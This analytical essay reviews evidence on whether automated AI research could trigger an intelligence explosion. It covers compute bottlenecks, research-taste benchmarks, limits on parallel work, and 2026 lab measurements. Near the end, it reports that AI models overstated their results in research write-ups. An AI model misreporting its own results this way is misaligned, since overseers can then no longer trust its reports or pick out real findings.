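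With N in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, the two inputs are perfect complements, and adding researchers without adding experiments has no effect.

Both calculations have labs spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute, but they measure its price differently. The baseline version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell. Labs were therefore shifting money towards something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. The other version uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. In that version, labs spent more and more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

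### What each answer implies for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would produce an explosion. In the notation of the Jones equation, where r is λ/β and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r(1 − γ) is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

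When σ is above 1, the condition does not depend on compute, and the estimates of r apply unchanged. When σ is exactly 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r must be above 3. Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could already set off an explosion.

These conditions determine only whether growth keeps accelerating forever, not how far it gets before the acceleration stops. With a σ of 0.83, growth can't accelerate forever, but a lab could still multiply its research effort by up to 32.

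### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest figure in the data is the labs' research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

Epoch AI gives a very different split, with about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute going to things other than final training runs. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts only the runs that produced a released model as final, and not the trial runs that prepare for them. Using the wrong ratio would bias the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time, because a constant error would shift every observation by the same amount. If research took a shrinking share, for example, compute per researcher grew more slowly than estimated, and the baseline σ of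 2.58 is too high.

The problem is worse for the near-frontier estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the calculation estimates the effect of a quantity it holds fixed. Its equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive than it looks because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

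The rest of the data also involved guesswork. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, but a lab may be unable to hire good people quickly, however much it pays.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. This is fair for the near-frontier version, where the estimates stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. But the baseline estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. A σ of 0.89 makes compute and labour complements, but just barely, and the margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, it would put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's research effort, which would hardly limit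 the early stages.

Neither version is clearly right. The baseline has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest better tests. A lab could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI systems for the extra labour to save money. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

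Doublings would be too small to settle much, however. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1, and 46% if σ is 2. A manager could hardly tell these increases apart. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises by factors of 2, 10 and 30 respectively. A useful experiment would therefore need to give some teams many times more labour than others, which AI systems are starting to make possible.

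### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection

A few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Tom Davidson replied to the bottleneck objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection relied on estimates from other industries, such as the σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing that researchers at Epoch AI had cited. At that value, with equal weights, unlimited labour could make AI software progress only about 6 times faster. Davidson had heard of economic estimates that correspond to a σ of between 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times.

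Davidson expected a higher σ in AI research for several reasons. The economic studies usually cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula across the enormous range that automated researchers would create. The studies also count workers without allowing for them becoming cleverer or thinking faster. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

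These are good reasons to distrust a number from manufacturing, but weaker reasons to believe any other number. A reorganised lab would still have to find methods that use less computing power.

Davidson also estimates σ from a guess about the maximum speed-up in software progress that unlimited superintelligent researchers could achieve. He finds it implausible that this maximum is below 10 times, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30. He therefore thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He formed this view by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as improving every part of the software or stopping bad runs early. The range for σ restates his guess about the maximum speed-up, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

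His most important argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as it keeps testing models of the same ability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and computing power would no longer set the limit.

Labs, however, want to improve their best models, which keep getting larger. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from trials that are ever smaller relative to the main run. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but the number of researchers grew rapidly over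 the same period, which may have hidden a slowdown.

Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. He defined one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. If software progress triples effective compute each year, an increase that large takes about ten and a half years.

Because ideas get harder to find, a ceiling of 32 times today's research effort is probably too low for this. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that software efficiency is now growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If research effort immediately rose 32-fold and stayed there, software would be about 36 times better after a year, far short of 100,000 times. An explosion on Davidson's definition therefore needs more than a σ slightly below 1. It almost certainly also requires that useful experiments need less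 and less computing power as software improves, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point.

### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Eli Lifland, approached the problem without any data in the AI Futures Project post on slow corporations. They asked readers to imagine three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
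| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All typical of a leading lab | A normal mixture | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. They get 50 years of working time in each calendar year, but from their point of view the chips run 50 times slower, so the table lists a fiftieth as many chips for them.

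Most people expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that if losing so much labour would slow progress that much, gaining even more should speed it up by at least as much, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

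The substitution formula may explain this. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a lab that loses 99% of its labour keeps about a fiftieth of its research effort, but a lab that gets 100 times as much labour only doubles it. Greenblatt compares this to a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but 100 times as much would hardly improve it. He doubts that AI labs are in this position. The computing power available for research has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if labour and computing power were in balance now.

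In the comments under the post, one reader called this a straw man and argued that the number of near-frontier experiments limits research, and that this number did not grow ten-millionfold. The reader asked whether any number of experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models, since experiments on models that weak may not have shown whether the ideas worked. Another commenter guessed that labs usually test new algorithms with at least a hundredth of the computing power used for the final run.

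Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could plan for a final training run about 1,000 times smaller than the largest it could run, and do many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would lose a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At 20 times the normal pace, the lab would make up the loss in less than three months. The plan works only if models that small are capable enough for experiments on them to reveal the next important idea.

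Another objection is that some of SlowCorp's failure would come from the sudden change in conditions rather than the lack of labour. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher but can't finish an ordinary training run in its one week, because labs have adapted their methods to having far fewer chips and far more time. A fairer comparison would use a company from a world where research had always been done under SlowCorp's conditions, though the commenter who raised this had no idea how fast such a company would be. AutomatedCorp, by contrast, would have plenty of working time to adapt.

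The thought experiment is useful for exposing inconsistent opinions about labour. It can't establish how much adding labour would help, because it starts from an untested guess about SlowCorp.

### How thinking can save computing

In his criticism of "thinkism", Kevin Kelly argued that thought can't replace experiments. In AI research, it may still reduce the computing power they need, in at least three ways. Researchers can design smaller trials, get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, or choose trials that are more likely to teach them something.

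All of these would raise x, the factor for learning from small trials, which Whitfill and Wu treated as constant in their model. If automated researchers made x ten times larger, a lab would in effect have ten times as many near-frontier experiments, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 20.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. They created eight open-ended research tasks and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. In an example task that they published but did not use, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

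Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two roles to separate research taste from programming skill. The researcher, who could be a person or a model, described each experiment in words. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. Each attempt was limited to one H100 chip, 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall, with one experiment running at a time.

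The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and paid them to read about their subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard. Each model attempted each task six times.

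The main measure is how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finishes with after 40, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much, $282 a run compared with $9,123.

The comparison is strict in one respect, since it sets the model's typical attempt against the best human one. But Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, which is why the interval is so wide. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across the 20 models they tested, in which efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

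The newest models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but the best answer they eventually find has improved far more slowly. Measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, the models' performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of a recent acceleration. A lab looking for the next Transformer might care more about the quality of the best answer than about speed.

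### Paying for experiments with thought

The 40 hours cover only the experiments, so a model's thinking time was restricted only by the overall time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn tested directly whether more thinking saves computing. They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions and to decide in advance when it would abandon a run. Its total cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, but the interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain might be due to chance.

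AI systems also use chips when they plan and program experiments. In these tests, that work cost more than the chip time for the experiments themselves, which accounted for at most $100 of the $282. At a leading lab, a single experiment can occupy thousands of chips, so even very long deliberation would use little computing power by comparison. Extra deliberation is therefore more worthwhile for large experiments, provided that it helps as much there.

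Researchers save the most computing power when they can predict an experiment's result and skip running it. To test how well models can make such predictions, Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main tests. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two figures. Progress has been slow, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap only in 2030.

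Some of the experts' habits were still better than Claude Fable 5.1's. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea halfway through.

### From one chip to a frontier lab

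An H100 performs about a quadrillion operations a second, so the whole computing budget for a TasteVal attempt is roughly a two-thousandth of what was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The tasks reward the best result at that size and don't test whether an improvement would still work in a model thousands of times larger. Promising ideas often fail at that step, and it is where compute is most likely to be the limit. An AI could be excellent at choosing small experiments and still need as many large ones as a person does to find out which ideas work in larger models.

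Progress is also easier to measure on these tasks than in real research. Scoring is reliable and usually takes less than 10 minutes, whereas researchers at a lab often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 figure also understates how the model would compare under equal conditions, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

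TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem, though much of research taste lies in finding a good one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' research proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. This gap may partly reflect fashion, since a proposal can be good even if nobody published anything like it. People also often disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on the better one, and still estimated that a human researcher would match the test's answers only 77% of the time.

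Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Forecasts would change considerably if the recent trend carried over to frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into the AI Futures Project's model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. The share of simulations in which improving taste alone was enough to keep research accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments, and that models gain as much on thousands of chips working in parallel as on one.

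## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once

Even with enough chips, a large research workforce can run short of useful work. A car factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many cars, because it can do everything it did before twice over. But a lab that doubles its researchers and chips may not double its useful output. If both halves discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first.

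Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models understate the limits on parallel research. The exponent λ in the Jones equation accounts for some duplicated work, but under that equation a large enough workforce could still make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell's counterexample is a team of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

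### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell calls tools like this simulator "parallelization technology", a term that covers anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them at the same time. If a lab has a million automated researchers but can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, it gets the work of 10,000.

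He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input in the past. Automation could reverse this, because the number of researchers might grow much faster than the tools for coordinating them. He distinguishes three cases:

- **The explosion is unchanged** if parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow.
- **The explosion is slower** if the technology improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances.
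- **Growth is faster but doesn't keep accelerating** if the technology improves only quickly enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.

The table below uses the Jones equation to show roughly how large the differences are. It uses Chan and colleagues' values, with the first doubling of software taking 4.5 months, and assumes the lab already has more researchers than it can use. The exact thresholds depend on how fast ideas get harder to find.

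| Extra researchers the lab can use after each doubling of software | What happens | Time until progress is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% or more | The usual explosion | 17 months |
| 80% | A slower explosion | About 35 months |
| 65% | Steady exponential growth | Never |
| 50% | Growth slows down | Never |

Nobody has measured which row applies to AI research. This weakens the case for an explosion based on past values of r, the returns to research. In both Trammell's model and the standard one, there is no explosion if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If software has improved faster, an explosion follows in the standard model, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how quickly labs learn to use more researchers at once.

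### Waiting and coordinating

One reason for the limit is what Trammell calls serial depth. Training runs and experiments include calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and the result of one trial often determines what the next should be. More chips let a lab run more of these sequences in parallel, but shortening any one sequence requires better technology, such as faster chips.

A lab could in principle avoid waiting by trying every possibility at once. Suppose a project has six stages with ten options at each, and the best choice at one stage depends on the choices before it. Researchers who work through the stages in order need 60 trials, while testing every combination at once takes a million. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, storing every possible version would take a structure too large for light to cross in the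 age of the universe.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions. Copies of an AI system have advantages here because they can start with identical weights (the model's parameters) and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, though the number would still be finite.

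Solomonoff had gone further, expecting closely linked machines to achieve more together than the same number working separately. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Agents with a shared directory worked on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar problems. A team that communicated did as well as four times as many agents working alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the team. But independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress, and both conditions are common in AI research.

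Identical weights also give the copies the same blind spots. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of noticing an idea, somebody will almost certainly notice it, but if they all think exactly alike, the chance stays at 1%. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the lack of diversity among today's models a severe limitation but expects it to be fixable because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. AI teams might eventually be more varied than human ones.

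### How long each round takes

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, studied the delay in the whole loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time needed to go around the loop once the "generation time". In the Jones equation, every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one, so there is no generation time. In practice, a lab has to design, build and often train an improved system before that system can do any research.

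Growth can become infinite in a limited time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. If every round takes at least a month, a lab completes at most twelve a year. Each brings a finite gain, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains become.

| Length of successive rounds | Gain in each round | Does growth become infinite by a definite date? |
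| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 year | Grows enormously each time | No |
| 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Grows enormously each time | No, because the rounds shorten too slowly |
| 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | The same fixed amount | Yes, after 2 years |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But that changes only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing better pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

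He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would happen in phases. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into much faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit on their ability.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe training runs that take three months. If every round of improvement needed one, a lab could complete only four rounds a year. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. To reach that in four rounds, each round would have to improve software 18-fold, which takes more than two and a half years at today's pace. Starting several runs on staggered dates wouldn't shorten each round, because a model can't help design its successor until its own training has finished.

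But a lab can choose to train for less time. Suppose it has a fixed number of chips and wants the best model it can get by a certain date. If it starts later, it can use better algorithms but has less time to train. If software improves at a continuous rate of g per year, the best run lasts 1/g years. That is about 11 months if software triples each year. It falls to three months if software improves about 3.6 times as fast as this, and to 33 days if it improves ten times as fast. Runs still can't become arbitrarily short, but the minimum may be far below three months.

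In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord considered an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. He didn't think a limit on generation time would make automated research safe, since a steady tenfold speedup would still bring a decade of progress every year. He suggested requiring leading labs to report their generation times, because no one can tell from growth rates alone whether an explosion is under way.

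### Two enormous proofs

The largest AI teams with published results have mostly worked on mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language for such proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which statements depend on which and helps agents decide what to prove next.

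In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a blueprint, but the work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record that somebody had to resolve.

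A proof is unusually easy to divide. Lean allows placeholders for missing proofs, so an agent can rely on a statement that another agent is still trying to prove. Ten agents can work on ten steps of a proof at once, provided that all ten statements are true and fit together. Researchers can't do this with experiments, because they don't know the result of an experiment until it ends. They can guess the result, but if they guess wrong, any work that relied on the guess is wasted.

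The checker also determines whether each piece is correct, and a theorem that passes stays true whatever the other agents do. An improvement to an AI model is much less dependable, since it may stop helping in a larger model or when combined with another change.

The agents also had an existing proof to follow, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, which had taken years of failed attempts and a year of repairs. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Researchers looking for a better way to train AI have no existing solution to follow.

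Even proofs contain long chains of steps that depend on one another. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an AI system that formalised several theorems used in the classification of finite simple groups. In its proof of one of these, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 links. Han (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that the whole proof contained 30,298 statements. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, unlimited agents could finish at most 66 times faster than one. The system ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes that might affect the whole project one at a time, which was 4.2 times faster than working without parallel tasks.

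Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team. They also used a newer model, had general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me, and started with 47 lemmas proved in the first attempt, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from team size.

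Judging by the token counts, team size explains only part of the ninefold speedup. The first team, with dozens of agents, wrote about six billion tokens. The second, with 1,000 agents, wrote about a third as many, so it produced text only about three times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from needing less text. Each agent on the larger team must on average have written much less per hour. Some may have been waiting for Lean or for each other, but the totals are not detailed enough to confirm this.

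Researchers who must agree on a direction may be harder to coordinate than agents proving separate statements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Proving a lemma fits the first case well, while deciding which experiments should get the lab's chips is closer to the second.

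### An experiment with larger and larger teams

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly. A lab would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language-model program, more efficient to train. The lab could then find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size.

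The fixed period matters because a team that makes less progress in its second month may have used up the easy improvements. Comparing teams that start from the same code over the same period reduces this problem, although a larger team will still use up the easy improvements sooner. The lab could also give 10 agents 100 days and 1,000 agents one day. Both groups would have the same total working time, so if the smaller group got further, the lab would know that some of the work couldn't be done in parallel.

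The lab would also have to decide how to divide the chips. If every group had the same number of chips, a large group might stop improving because it couldn't run enough experiments, even if its members coordinated perfectly. Giving every agent its own chips would avoid this but make the largest trials expensive.

Trammell has also suggested studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time, but if many help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. Either study would be much cheaper on NanoGPT than on a leading company's models, but because NanoGPT's training runs are short, researchers would learn little about projects in which each round takes months.

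## What AI companies and evaluators measured in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether progress had sped up. Nobody has yet run Trammell's experiment with larger and larger teams of agents.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for its own systems, up from a few per cent before the company released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic published these figures in *When AI builds itself*, along with the results of a test it repeats for every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster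 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, gives a broader figure. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. It almost certainly did not keep growing at that rate, which would have brought it to 100% in October. At the end of that month, METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

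In its September account, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. By that measure, AI was doing about three-quarters of the organisation's work.

### Why a large share can mean a small speedup

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on staff work and five on waiting for experiments. If AI does 80% of the staff work almost instantly, the project takes six weeks, which is 1.7 times as fast. If people need an extra week to check what the AI did, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes code review as the company's new constraint.

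AI also changes which work a company does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work employees did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, such as building optional tools. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

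The extra code can still be evidence of a real speedup. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. In a simple calculation, coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, and the researcher keeps spending the same share of time on it. Output then doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. With a weight of one-half, output would rise by a factor of 2.8. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

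In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though they used much weaker models.

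When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR added that research could speed up substantially long before AI did all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

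METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Most of the figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure for a slightly earlier set of models comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement).

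| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI before Anthropic added its latest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| AECI with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

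METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading. METR also warns that models are approaching the maximum scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

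METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup, with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times what it was before, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

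The most important question for the scenario of many AI researchers is whether something will soon stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers cannot see how METR treated the supply of chips for experiments.

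Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, since competitors would benefit from knowing what is holding a lab back or which improvements helped it most. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR staff also had no access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

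In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

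The doubling applies to tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several public measures and found it on three, mainly in programming and mathematics. Labs train their models heavily in these fields because a computer can check the answers.

Pretraining loss, the measure used in the 2020 scaling laws, avoids this problem because it shows how well a model predicts text before any such training. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore make much better automated researchers without changing its loss curve.

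### Research without an answer key

In October 2026, for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

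The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and other researchers had presumably spent the same months on ideas that failed, so a typical human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. A lab running 10,000 copies would need only one of them to find the method, but it would then have to pick out that copy's report from 9,999 others, many of them also claiming success. That is difficult if the models exaggerate.

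In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported a test of agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

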